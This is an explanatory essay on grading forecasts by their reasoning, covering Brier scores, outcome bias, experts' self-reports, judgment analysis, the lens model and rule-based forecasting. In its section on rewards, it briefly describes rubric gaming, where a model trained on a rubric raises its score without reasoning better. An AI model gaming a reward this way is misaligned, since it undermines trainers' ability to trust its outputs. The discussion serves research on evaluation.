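# Turning forecasters' unstated methods into rubrics that a machine can apply

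## Judging a forecast by its reasoning

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as 30% for rain tomorrow or 5% for a change of government by the summer. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, also require that the forecaster use only the information available when committing to the number, and that the question come with a date and a rule for deciding the answer. Weather services issue forecasts like this every day, and so do intelligence analysts, investment firms and volunteers in forecasting tournaments, who work largely by judgment and often add a written explanation, called a rationale.

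Some forecasters are consistently better than others, and they seem to reason in regular ways that few of them have written down. Researchers have recently been trying to turn these methods into a list of scorable features of good reasoning, so that a language model can grade a forecast's rationale before the outcome is known.

By July 2026, several AI systems had probably matched "superforecasters", the people with the best tournament records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. However, the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal open tournament, for the first time. As Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out, such systems can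 also explain the reasoning behind their numbers, which gives a grader plenty of reasoning to assess.

### Two analysts and a trade agreement

Suppose the question is whether a government will sign a trade agreement by a set date. Ministers have told reporters the deal is close. An experienced analyst says 20% because she discounts official statements until a legal or budgetary step follows, and so far there is no bill and no money has been budgeted. A second analyst says 90% on instinct.

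Her habit about official statements is one part of her method. She might also have started from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. Here the base rate would be the share of agreements at a similar stage that governments signed by the announced date.

The usual way to grade a forecast is to wait for the outcome and compute a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, total confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Brier (1950) proposed the measure for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. His original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the modern score for a yes-or-no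 question.

Now assume, for the sake of the arithmetic, that the experienced analyst is exactly right and the true chance of a signature is 20%.

| | Government signs (1 time in 5) | Government does not sign (4 times in 5) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced analyst, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Second analyst, 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The last column weights each score by how often it would occur. For the second analyst that is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65. The general formula takes only a few lines. Write p for the forecast and q for the true chance. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1−p)²; otherwise the score is p². So:

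expected score = q(1−p)² + (1−q)p²
= p² − 2pq + q
= (p−q)² + q(1−q)

The last line comes from adding and subtracting q². The term (p−q)² comes from the forecaster's own error, and is zero for the experienced analyst and 0.7², or 0.49, for her colleague. The term q(1−q), here 0.16, comes from the uncertainty of the world and is the same for everyone who answers the question. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, derives the same result with p and q swapped and calls this second term "irreducible randomness".

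The formula also settles a worry that Brier had in 1950, that weather forecasters could end up "playing the system" by reporting whatever would score well instead of what they thought would happen. The error term is smallest when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by stating the probability she believes. Statisticians call such a score proper.

### Why the result is a poor guide

But the government signs one time in five. When it does, the second analyst scores 0.01 and the experienced analyst scores 0.64, and a manager who looks only at the result will draw the wrong lesson about both. The Brier score is still working correctly. As Xu and colleagues note, a 70% forecast is well calibrated only in aggregate, since about three in ten such events should fail to occur, and no single event can show whether 70% was the right number.

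More questions make it easier to tell which forecaster is better, and an error as large as the second analyst's shows up quickly. If both analysts forecast ten independent questions of this kind, each with a true chance of 20%, he comes out ahead only if six or more of the events happen, which has a probability of less than 1%. Real forecasters are much closer together than that, so separating them takes many more questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares a forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off with an imaginary rival who knows the true chances. When those chances are around one half, the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions, and it takes 400 questions to bring that down to 2%. This is because squaring an error of 0.1 gives a penalty of only 0.01, which is tiny compared with the variation in scores due to chance. MacKay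 won his department's 2010 World Cup forecasting contest by a margin of 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that he probably got lucky.

Aldous simulated a tournament of 100 questions and 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 points. The most likely winner was around the hundredth most accurate contestant, and the best contestants never won. They gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same scores, while among the many slightly worse contestants, someone's errors happened to be in the right direction on most of the questions. The simulation simplifies by treating people's errors as independent, although people who read the same news tend to be wrong together. The effect also faded when Aldous made even the best contestants less accurate. Despite these limits, the result is a reason not to read too much into tournament rankings.

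Results also arrive late. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), who train AI forecasters, complain in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* that questions often take weeks or months to resolve. A new system does not appear on the main leaderboard of ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, until 50 days after submission. Forecasts over several years, which matter to many institutions, take much longer to check, and the Metaculus Cup cannot test them because it covers only about four months. If it takes hundreds of resolved questions to tell two good forecasters apart, and each question takes years to resolve, the comparison may not be finished during their careers.

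Checking whether a forecaster's answers to related questions fit together partly avoids the delay, without examining the reasoning. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) does this for language models. A forecaster who gives the trade agreement a 40% chance by June and a 30% chance by December has made a mistake that can be identified before either date. The paper reports a strong correlation between some of these checks and Brier scores across different forecasters, though part of it comes from stronger models being better at both. But the second analyst could pass by answering 90% for June and 95% for December with no basis for either number.

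### Grading the process

Outcome evaluation scores a forecast against what happened. Process evaluation scores how the forecaster reached it, including which evidence she used, how much weight she gave it, and whether the number follows from the argument. This idea has a long history in forecasting practice. *Key principles*, part of a standard OTexts textbook, recommends using checklists of relevant information and explicit decision rules, and requiring forecasters to document and justify what they did.

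People are bad at judging the reasoning behind a decision once they know the result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case described a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition whose physician went ahead with a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients and adds years of life for the rest. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, even though they had all the information the physician had and were supposed to be rating the quality of thinking. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, provides stronger evidence for this effect.

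This is the case for an outcome-blind judge, one that does not know how the forecast event turned out. A reviewer who has just watched the signing ceremony will think the experienced analyst was too cautious and be impressed by her colleague's instinct. Baron and Hershey do allow one use of outcomes. If a reviewer cannot see what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. A written rationale weakens this justification because it shows at least part of what the forecaster knew.

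A forecast's reasoning can be graded with a rubric, a term from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes their purpose as turning implicit judgments of quality into explicit standards that different evaluators can apply in the same way. A rubric for forecasts covers several dimensions of the reasoning, such as the use of base rates or the handling of sources. Each dimension contains criteria, which are single scorable statements with a rule for each score. For the trade agreement, one criterion might read: "The rationale separates what officials have announced from what they have enacted or funded." The forecaster could earn 0 if she treats the announcement as settling the matter, 1 if she notices that no legal or budgetary step has followed but doesn't account for this in her forecast,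 and 2 if she does.

The rubric also needs a rule for combining the scores. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), software for this kind of grading, lets each criterion carry a weight, which can be negative for things a good answer should avoid. Chai and colleagues use a simpler method. Their rubric for AI forecasters has five dimensions (search, evidence, inference, probability and the record the agent keeps of its own beliefs), each with three criteria scored 0, 1 or 2. They divide each dimension's total by its maximum of six and average the five results, so every stretch of work gets a number between 0 and 1. In most current research the judge, meaning whoever or whatever applies the rubric, is a language model, because paying experts to read tens of thousands of rationales would cost too much.

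A score that arrives within minutes can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, which is the number that training teaches a model to increase. An outcome reward for forecasting can be the Brier score with its sign flipped, so that higher is better. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models trained on that reward and on four other proper scores, using questions about news events that had already resolved. A process reward is based on the steps leading to the forecast. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to compute where something can check the answer, but they don't show which step led to success. Process rewards give fuller feedback but are easier to exploit if they are badly specified. A model trained on a rubric may learn to raise its score without reasoning any better, which is called rubric gaming.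 Brier could prove that forecasters do best under his score by reporting their honest probabilities, but there is no such proof for a rubric.

### From a habit to a measurement

Grading forecasts by the experienced analyst's standards takes three steps: find the method, write it as criteria, and check that the criteria measure skill.

A forecaster's usual way of reaching judgments is hard to identify because much of it is tacit, meaning that she has not stated it or cannot. She may say that she "reads the politics" and never mention budgets, even if budgets affect her judgments. A researcher can ask her about her method, fit a statistical model to many of her past judgments to infer what influences them, or ignore her account and search a large collection of rationales for features that tend to accompany accurate forecasts.

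Writing a forecaster's method as criteria means settling questions that she decides case by case, such as whether a draft bill or a minister's signature on a memorandum counts as a legal step. The criteria should be specific enough that two judges who have never met her would reach the same answer.

Checking whether a rubric measures skill requires outcomes, because a rubric can be clear, easy to apply and faithful to the expert and still reward habits that do nothing for accuracy. The check is to score a large number of old rationales whose outcomes are known and see whether the better-scoring ones went with better forecasts. A rubric that passes can then be used without outcomes. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used more than 55,000 forecasts with rationales from a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence research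 agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One of the sixty patterns they score is whether the forecaster looks to past occurrences or data, for instance by deriving a base rate. To reduce the effect of luck in single results, they average each forecaster's scores over a season's questions. They also compare each individual forecast with what other forecasters were saying at about the same time.

Even clear faults in reasoning need this check, because they may have little effect on accuracy. Chai and colleagues examined 150 records of AI agents working on 30 live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and verified by hand where the reasoning had gone wrong. Runs with errors picked the correct outcome about as often as runs without them. They conclude that outcomes cannot reveal faulty reasoning, but the result could also mean that those particular faults did not matter much to accuracy.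 Thirty questions are too few to settle this, especially with answers marked only right or wrong, which Aldous calls an "extremely inefficient" way to compare forecasters.

Scoring reasoning with a rubric differs from training a model to copy experts' forecasts, which requires only their numbers. A model trained on thousands of questions with the experienced analyst's probabilities attached may learn to say 20% about trade agreements, with or without learning her reasons, and it will also pick up her mistakes. Training on market prices is similar, but the model copies a crowd instead of one expert. Xu and colleagues point out that prices supply frequent targets long before a question resolves, but also reflect herding and the traders' own errors. A rubric does not prescribe a number. A third analyst who looked for the bill and the budget line, found a draft bill in committee and said 35%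 could score as well as the experienced analyst, while a model that said 20% because most things do not happen would score badly. One advantage of copying is that it can carry over parts of her judgment that nobody has managed to put into words, which a rubric cannot include.

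## What experts say they do and what their judgments show

Part of an expert's method may be tacit only because nobody has asked about it. An experienced analyst may know that she checks the budget before she believes a minister, and would say so if interviewed. Other knowledge is hard to put into words. She may sense from a ministry's press release that a deal is in trouble without being able to say what in the text suggests it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's phrase for this, "we can know more than we can tell". *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) repeats a story about a radiologist, famous for his diagnoses, who replied "Because it looks like it!" when someone asked why he took a shadow on an X-ray for a metastatic tumour.

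An expert can also describe her method sincerely and get it wrong. This error is harder to notice than a missing explanation because the account sounds complete. Nisbett and Wilson describe it by reversing Polanyi's phrase: "we sometimes tell more than we can know". If the analyst believes that she ignores official statements, but a minister's confident statement moves her forecast by ten points, a criterion copied from her account will not match how she forecasts.

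### Asking people why

Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer suggested it.

Another of their examples is closer to forecasting. Sixty students estimated how people had behaved on average in three experiments, and some of them first learned what one randomly chosen participant had done. Knowing this shifted their estimates a lot in some experiments and not at all in others, but the students said they had relied on it moderately in all three. An analyst who has just seen a market price may be no better at reporting how much it changed her forecast.

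Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons judge which causes would be plausible, rather than remembering how they decided. If so, an outsider should be able to guess the reasons equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long file about a job applicant in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed the effects from a one-line description of each fact.

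For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), and the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For the other three ratings (liking, sympathy and flexibility), the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. Researchers who later reanalyzed the experiment disputed the statistics and found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons.

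Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their studies cannot show that people are never right. *Telling Just What We Know*, a philosophical article from 2025, objects that the stocking study confuses the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. The article may be right about introspection, but the distinction doesn't help much with a rubric, because a cause that the expert cannot perceive still changes her forecast.

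Nisbett and Wilson expect people to underreport the influence of things that did not happen, because an absence is less noticeable than an event. This is a particular problem here because the experienced analyst's best evidence is that no bill exists and no money is in the budget.

The main reply came from Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They argue that people can report what they were paying attention to at the time, because it passed through short-term memory. The errors appear when people are asked about something they never attended to and have to infer an answer. The timing and wording of the question therefore matter. Experts asked "What are you considering now?" can report what is in memory, while those asked "How do you usually do these?" after fifty cases may be tempted to offer a theory. Ericsson and Simon's argument underlies the think-aloud method, in which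 experts talk while they work. It also implies that reports have gaps, since steps repeated often enough become automatic and can no longer be reported. A forecaster's account may therefore be least complete where she has had the most practice. But Ericsson and Simon stress that an incomplete report can still be right about what it contains.

Newer evidence supports self-report more than the stocking study did. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues compared the weights people said they gave to each attribute of their options with weights inferred from their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies, higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. However, people made these choices in controlled settings, which are very different from a forecaster reading the news.

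### Inferring the weights from the judgments

Judgment analysis, also called policy capturing, infers an expert's method from her judgments. The researcher chooses some cues, which are pieces of information that vary from case to case, and asks the expert to judge many cases in which the value of every cue is known. A regression then finds the weights for which the weighted sum of the cues best reproduces her judgments. Finally, the researcher asks the expert how much each cue mattered and compares her answers with the fitted weights.

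Here is a miniature version with two cues and four trade agreements.

| Ministers say the deal is close | A legal or budgetary step has followed | Analyst's forecast | Fitted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% | 5% |
| Yes | No | 20% | 25% |
| No | Yes | 50% | 55% |
| Yes | Yes | 80% | 75% |

Her forecasts average 50% when ministers are optimistic and 30% when they are not, so the weight on statements is 20 points. The same calculation gives 65% and 15% for the legal or budgetary step, a weight of 50. The fitted rule is:

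forecast = 5 + 20 × (statement) + 50 × (step)

where each cue counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose the analyst now divides 100 points between the cues according to how much she thinks they influenced her, and gives statements 10. The fitted weights imply 20 out of 70, or about 29. She relies on ministers more than she believes. A real study needs many more cases, since people do not treat identical cases identically.

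In a 1969 study, Slovic used analysis of variance, a close relative of regression, to analyze the judgments of two young stockbrokers. Broker A named 11 factors as the fewest he could comfortably base a recommendation on, including a company's near-term prospects, its dividend yield and several trends in its share price. Each factor took one of two values, such as high or low. Covering every combination would have required 2,048 companies, so Slovic constructed a balanced set of 128 imaginary ones. The brokers rated each company from 1 (a strong recommendation not to buy) to 9 (a strong recommendation to buy), which took each of them about ten hours.

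Broker A had recruited Broker B as someone with a similar approach, but their ratings correlated at only 0.32. Good near-term prospects raised A's average rating by 2.17 points and B's by 1.11. The yearly trend in earnings had the largest effect on B's ratings but, by itself, almost none on A's.

Broker A had given an elaborate rationale for each of his 11 factors, but five of them had no significant effect on his ratings when taken alone. Four of those five did affect his ratings in combination with other factors, so his account was better than the first result suggests. Only the number of shares outstanding had no detectable influence.

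Combinations of factors are closer to what a rubric needs than the weights on single factors. Broker A preferred a high dividend yield when a company's profit margin was falling and a low one when it was rising. When Slovic showed him the graph, he explained that a high dividend compensates for poor prospects, whereas in a growing company it suggests that too little money is going into growth. This could be the sort of unstated rule that judgment analysis is supposed to find, or a coincidence with a plausible explanation. With 11 factors there are 55 pairs to test, so at the usual 5% threshold about three would look significant by chance, and each broker had five significant pairs. Two pairs, both involving trading volume, appeared in almost the same form in both brokers' ratings, so they deserve more trust than the dividend rule.

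Each broker divided 100 points among the factors to show how much weight he thought he gave each one. Broker A's points were extremely close to his actual weights, and Broker B's less so, when weight was measured by how far each factor moved the average rating. Both were far off when it was measured by the share of variance each factor explained. The second measure squares the effects, so near-term prospects, which moved A's ratings about five times as much as the past year's performance did, explained about 26 times as much variance. Slovic preferred the first measure partly because experts ought to have some insight into their own weighting. That may be reasonable, but because this assumption helped him choose the measure, the close match is not evidence that experts have such insight.

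Two brokers are also a very small sample. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972) extended the approach in *Analyzing the use of information in investment decision making*, but they asked readers to treat their experiment as an illustration of the method because its sample and cases were limited.

Nisbett and Wilson noticed that almost the only studies in which people accurately described the weights they gave to different factors were those of brokers and clinicians. They suspected that these professionals were repeating what they had been taught. To check, they proposed asking a broker what weights a neighbouring broker uses. If his answer predicts his own ratings as well as his self-description does, the self-description adds nothing. The same check would suit forecasters, many of whom have learned to say that they start from a base rate.

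A poor match between an expert's stated method and their actual judgments does not prove that the expert has poor insight. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which applies judgment analysis to people's ratings of AI responses, notes that the expert may have judged inconsistently, or that the researcher's cues may not correspond to the qualities the expert had in mind.

### The lens model

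Slovic's analysis describes the brokers' judgments but doesn't show whether they were accurate, because the companies were imaginary and had no share prices to compare them with. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model covers both the judgment and the outcome. A forecaster cannot observe the future directly and has to infer it from cues, as if through a lens. The outcome is related to the same cues, usually with different weights from the ones she gives them. Her accuracy depends on how well her use of the cues matches their real relation to the outcome.

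Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set this out as two regressions on the same cues, one for the judgments and one for the outcomes. Each leaves a residual, the part that a weighted sum of the cues cannot reproduce. The lens model equation combines them:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √[(1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²)]

All the terms are correlations. The table's last column gives averages from Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis of 78 works, which covers 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments.

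| Term | What it measures | Example | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| rₐ, achievement | How closely judgments follow outcomes | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| G, matching | How closely the predictions of the two regressions agree | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Rₑ, predictability | How well the cues predict outcomes | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Rₛ, consistency | How well the cues predict the expert's judgments | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C, residual agreement | Whether the two residuals go together | 0 | 0.05 |

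In the example, C is zero, so the second half of the equation is zero, leaving 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.43. The analyst weighs the cues nearly as well as anyone could. She falls short mostly because the cues predict the outcome only moderately well, and partly because she is inconsistent.

C reflects knowledge that the regressions miss, such as a cue that the researcher left out or a rule about combinations of cues. If C were 0.17, the average for studies of experts, the second half would add 0.17 × √(0.64 × 0.36), or about 0.08, and her achievement would rise to 0.51.

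Achievement in this sense does not guarantee a good Brier score. If the analyst added ten points to every forecast, the correlation would stay the same, but her probabilities would be wrong.

### Models that outperform their experts

The regression fitted to the analyst's judgments uses her weights, including any mistaken ones, but applies them identically every time. Its consistency is therefore 1 and there is no residual, so its correlation with the outcomes is G × Rₑ. In the example that is 0.54, compared with 0.43 for the analyst. Although the regression is fitted only to her judgments, it predicts better than she does because it leaves out the variation in them that is unrelated to the outcome.

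Replacing people with models fitted to their judgments is called bootstrapping, and Lewis Goldberg and Robyn Dawes were studying it by the early 1970s. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average correlation with outcomes of 0.64 for such models, against 0.55 for the people they were fitted to. They caution that the models were tested on the same cases used to set their weights, and that a proper test would use new ones. These figures come from an earlier version of their paper, which covered 259 tasks. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249, so its averages may differ slightly. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for problems such as measurement error, and so may have misjudged how well bootstrapping works.

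In the example, the analyst overtakes the model once C exceeds about 0.23, because her knowledge beyond the weighted cues then adds more accuracy than her inconsistency removes. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the model's advantage was smaller for judges with more expertise and for those who had to find or infer the cues themselves, as forecasters usually do. In tasks with more than three cues, judges who worked out the cues themselves averaged 0.62, while those who were given them averaged 0.46. The comparison is rough because the tasks and studies differed. Still, someone has to discover the draft bill before a model of the analyst can give it any weight.

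Consistency also preserves an expert's regular mistakes. In *Are All Experts Equally Good?*, Ban and Mansour (2018) found that individual stock analysts repeatedly erred in the same direction when forecasting the same company's earnings. Correcting for these biases improved on the average forecast by 15% for companies in the S&P 500. Giving more weight to the analysts with the best predicted accuracy, without correcting for bias, improved on it by only 3%. A model fitted to one of these analysts would reproduce the bias, and so would a rubric if somebody had written down the habit that caused it as good practice.

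### Why a good fit does not reveal the reasoning

Fitted weights can match an expert's forecasts closely and still miss the expert's method. For the four trade agreements, the fitted rule accounts for 97% of the variance in the analyst's forecasts, and it always adds 20 points for an optimistic minister. The analyst actually adds 10 points when no legal or budgetary step has followed and 30 when one has. The regression averages these two values and so omits the condition that is central to her method.

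The real judgments of Slovic's brokers show the same thing. Single factors accounted for about 72% of the variance in Broker A's ratings, and combinations of factors for only 7%. Similar results in earlier studies had led other researchers to conclude that people mostly add up cues. But measured by how much they changed his average ratings, combinations made up 27% of the total effect.

Correlated cues cause a different difficulty. Suppose one analyst gives a bill 80% of the weight and a budget line 20%, and another does the reverse. If bills and budget lines turn up independently, and each is equally variable, the two analysts' forecasts have a correlation of 0.47, and a regression can easily tell them apart. If the two cues have a correlation of 0.9, as they might when governments nearly always fund what they legislate, the forecasts have a correlation of 0.96:

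[2(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.9(0.8² + 0.2²)] ÷ [0.8² + 0.2² + 2(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2)] = 0.932 ÷ 0.968 = 0.96

If each analyst's judgments were slightly inconsistent, the regression could give either analyst the other's weights and fit almost as well. This does little harm if the aim is to predict their judgments, but a rubric based on the wrong weights would have forecasters look for a bill when the expert was looking for money.

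Weights fitted to a judge's choices can be stable without showing how the judge reached those choices. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits weights to the choices of language models that compare pairs of answers, using each model's own ratings of the answers' attributes. Separate halves of the data gave nearly the same weights. But when the researchers replaced each model's own ratings with one shared set, they could still predict about 82% of the choices, the same as before. The paper therefore treats the weights as a description of the models' behaviour, not of the computation inside them.

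To separate two explanations that fit equally well, a researcher needs cases where they predict different judgments, such as a bill that has passed without any funding. Slovic's balanced design produces such cases because every value of one factor appears equally often with every value of another. Factors are seldom balanced this way in real cases. Among the studies in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection whose cues could be classified, every field study had some overlap among the cues, while most laboratory studies had none. A researcher can invent the unfunded bill and ask an analyst about it, but an analyst who has rarely met one may have to make up a rule on the spot.

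## Drawing out a method by interview, observation and reading

An interviewer can use real cases instead of invented ones, either by listening while the analyst forecasts an agreement or by taking her back through one she forecast last year. Both methods keep her talking about a particular agreement, so she is less likely to offer the general theories people give when asked how they usually decide.

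### Interviews built around real cases

In think-aloud protocol analysis, the interviewer gives the expert a realistic task and asks her to say what she is thinking as she works. He does not ask her to explain why, because that would make her look for a justification, and if she goes quiet he only reminds her to keep talking. Afterwards he transcribes the recording, splits it into short statements and labels each one as, say, a cue she noticed or a change to her estimate. If she opens the budget before the minister's speech for nine of the ten agreements she assesses, he has found a regular step in her method, even if she never describes it as a rule.

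The critical decision method relies on an expert's memory of a past incident. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor published it in 1989, drawing on interviews with fire commanders. The interviewer asks for one incident in which the expert's experience made a difference and lets her tell the story without interruption. Together they put the events on a timeline and mark the points where she could have decided otherwise. He then asks what she noticed at each point, what she expected to happen next and what else she considered. Finally, he asks what she would have done if the facts had been different. For example, if the budget had contained money for the agreement, would she have gone from 20% to 50%, or waited for a bill? A forecaster usually knows how the question resolved, and may remember more doubt than she had at the time. The interviewer can avoid this by choosing forecasting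 questions that are still open.

Cognitive task analysis is the general name for methods like these and for a longer procedure that combines them. In that procedure, the researcher reads about the work, interviews several experts separately about the same task, and lists every action, decision and cue. The experts then correct the lists until they agree on one version.

How much experts leave out is easiest to measure when the task has a standard sequence of steps. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills*, Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. The surgeons left out about half of the actions and nearly three quarters of the decisions on a full list compiled through cognitive task analysis. In later interviews, prompting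 raised the share of all steps they described from 44% to 66%, which still left out a third. The sample was tiny, and the list contained only five decisions. The list also came from surgeons' own accounts, so it could not include a step that all of them forgot. Forecasting has no standard sequence, so an interviewer can't easily tell how much of an analyst's method is still missing.

### Ninety-nine rules from five forecasters

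The closest early precedent for a forecasting rubric is a set of if-then rules in *Rule-Based Forecasting* (Collopy and Armstrong, 1992). The rules forecast yearly figures, such as a company's sales, by combining four simple methods. The random walk repeats the latest figure, linear regression draws a straight line through the whole history, and two versions of exponential smoothing follow the recent trend. The right weight for each method depends on what the figures look like, and the researchers hoped that experts could tell them how to choose it.

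They started with a survey of 49 practitioners and academics, who had few firm views. For example, 44% had no opinion on whether simpler models do better with very random data, while 32% agreed that they do and 24% disagreed. Collopy then interviewed five specialists, including Armstrong. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001) recall in a later chapter, also called *Rule-Based Forecasting*, that these interviews produced few usable rules because the experts spoke vaguely and seldom said when a rule applied.

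Collopy gave the same five people graphs of six time series and recorded them as they talked through how they would forecast each one. Most of the rules came from these sessions. Even experts who thought they had already described their method well added new points. But they overlooked conditions that did not occur in any of the six series, and further sessions with one of them continued for several months.

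The experts had recommended the random walk for unstable series, but a program needs to know how much weight to give it. For the short-range trend, the rule base starts with 0% on the random walk, 20% on regression and 40% on each smoothing method. If the recent trend is unstable, one rule moves 20 points from the smoothing methods to the random walk. Suppose regression puts growth at 4 units a year and both smoothing methods put it at 10. The random walk always predicts zero growth, so the combined estimate falls by 2 units:

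before: 0 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.8
after: 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.8

Numbers like these came mostly from the researchers. One expert wanted to reduce an irregular trend by a "fair amount". The researchers took this to mean 25% a year, tested values from 15% to 35% on 18 series, and adjusted the figure towards values that forecast better while keeping it close to 25%. A computer search for the best weights fitted the old data better, but it often produced rules that did not seem sensible or that did worse on new data.

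The system had 99 rules and used 18 features of the data. Software could calculate some of the features, but a person had to look at a graph to decide whether the recent trend was unstable. The rules therefore recorded what experts do about an unstable trend, but not how they recognize one. When Collopy and Armstrong labelled 36 series independently, they agreed on 89% of the labels on average. They note that they had experience in common, and two people without it might agree less.

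They tuned the rules on 36 series from the M-competition, a contest between forecasting methods, and tested them on 90 others in three batches, retuning after each of the first two. They mainly compared the rules with an equally weighted average of standard methods. The rules' median error was 13% lower one year ahead and 42% lower six years ahead.

Gardner (1999), in *Rule-Based Forecasting vs. Damped-Trend Exponential Smoothing*, later tried a single method, damped-trend smoothing, on the same 90 series. This method continues the recent trend but flattens it a little more each year. The table averages the median percentage errors from the three batches.

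| Method | One year ahead | Six years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 5.8% | 26.0% |
| Equal weights | 3.5% | 20.7% |
| The 99 rules | 3.0% | 11.9% |
| Damped trend | 2.8% | 14.8% |

The rules kept an advantage at six years, but its size varied between batches, and Gardner concludes that it is hard to call them consistently more accurate. The rules already flattened trends under uncertainty, so a single formula that does this automatically may have captured much of what took months of interviews to collect.

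Other follow-ups were more favourable. A 1996 system that identified features and chose methods automatically did about as well as the original. In *An Application of Rule-based Forecasting to a Situation Lacking Domain Knowledge*, Adya, Collopy and colleagues (2000) cut the rules to 64 and entered them in a later competition with 3,003 series, where they beat equal weights on yearly data but not on monthly or quarterly data.

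The competition gave the researchers little information about what the figures measured, which may have made the rules less accurate. In the original data, when the researchers could say what was driving the figures, the typical error was 0.55 times the random walk's for the rules and 0.71 times for equal weights. For the 22 series where they could not, it was 0.87 times for the rules and 0.83 times for equal weights. Much of the rules' benefit seems to have depended on having someone who knew the subject.

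Good forecasts from the whole set of rules are weak evidence for any one rule. While converting the program to another language, Adya and colleagues found ten rules that differed between the code and the published text. Correcting them did not significantly change the results, and removing more than a third of the rules reduced accuracy only somewhat.

One rule did pass separate tests. The rule is to ignore a past trend that runs against the forces acting on the figures, such as a rise in metal prices while extraction is getting cheaper. Armstrong and colleagues report that in four other data sets, a standard method that continued such trends had errors 11% to 25% larger than the random walk's one period ahead, and 56% to 120% larger over longer periods.

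These comparisons show that the rules could be useful, but not that the rules reproduced how the five experts work, because none of the comparisons included the experts' own forecasts.

### The bottleneck in expert systems

Builders of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists, had the same difficulty in medicine and engineering. Interviews took so long and yielded so little that Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, called knowledge acquisition its bottleneck. In *Expert Systems for Forecasting*, Collopy, Adya and Armstrong (2001) found that expert systems outperformed unaided people in six comparisons, did worse in one and tied in one. Against bootstrapped models, which are built from experts' judgments, they did worse in two comparisons and tied in two. Those four comparisons are weak evidence, but they give no reason to think that asking experts produces more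 accurate rules than modelling their judgments.

Later researchers found ways to work without the interviews. *Telescope* (2023) traces a line of work from Collopy and Armstrong's rules to systems that use data to learn which forecasting method suits which series.

A language model can apply a criterion written in ordinary words, so nobody has to turn a "fair amount" into 25% before the program will run. This removes part of the bottleneck, but it also removes a safeguard. Collopy and Armstrong could not avoid noticing that the phrase was vague, because they had to choose a number. A language model will return a score even if every reader would understand the criterion differently.

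### Testing the experts first

Collopy and Armstrong's five specialists were active researchers who had each written a book on forecasting, but this does not show that they forecast accurately. Structured expert judgment tests experts before relying on them. Roger Cooke set out its best-known version, the classical model, in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991).

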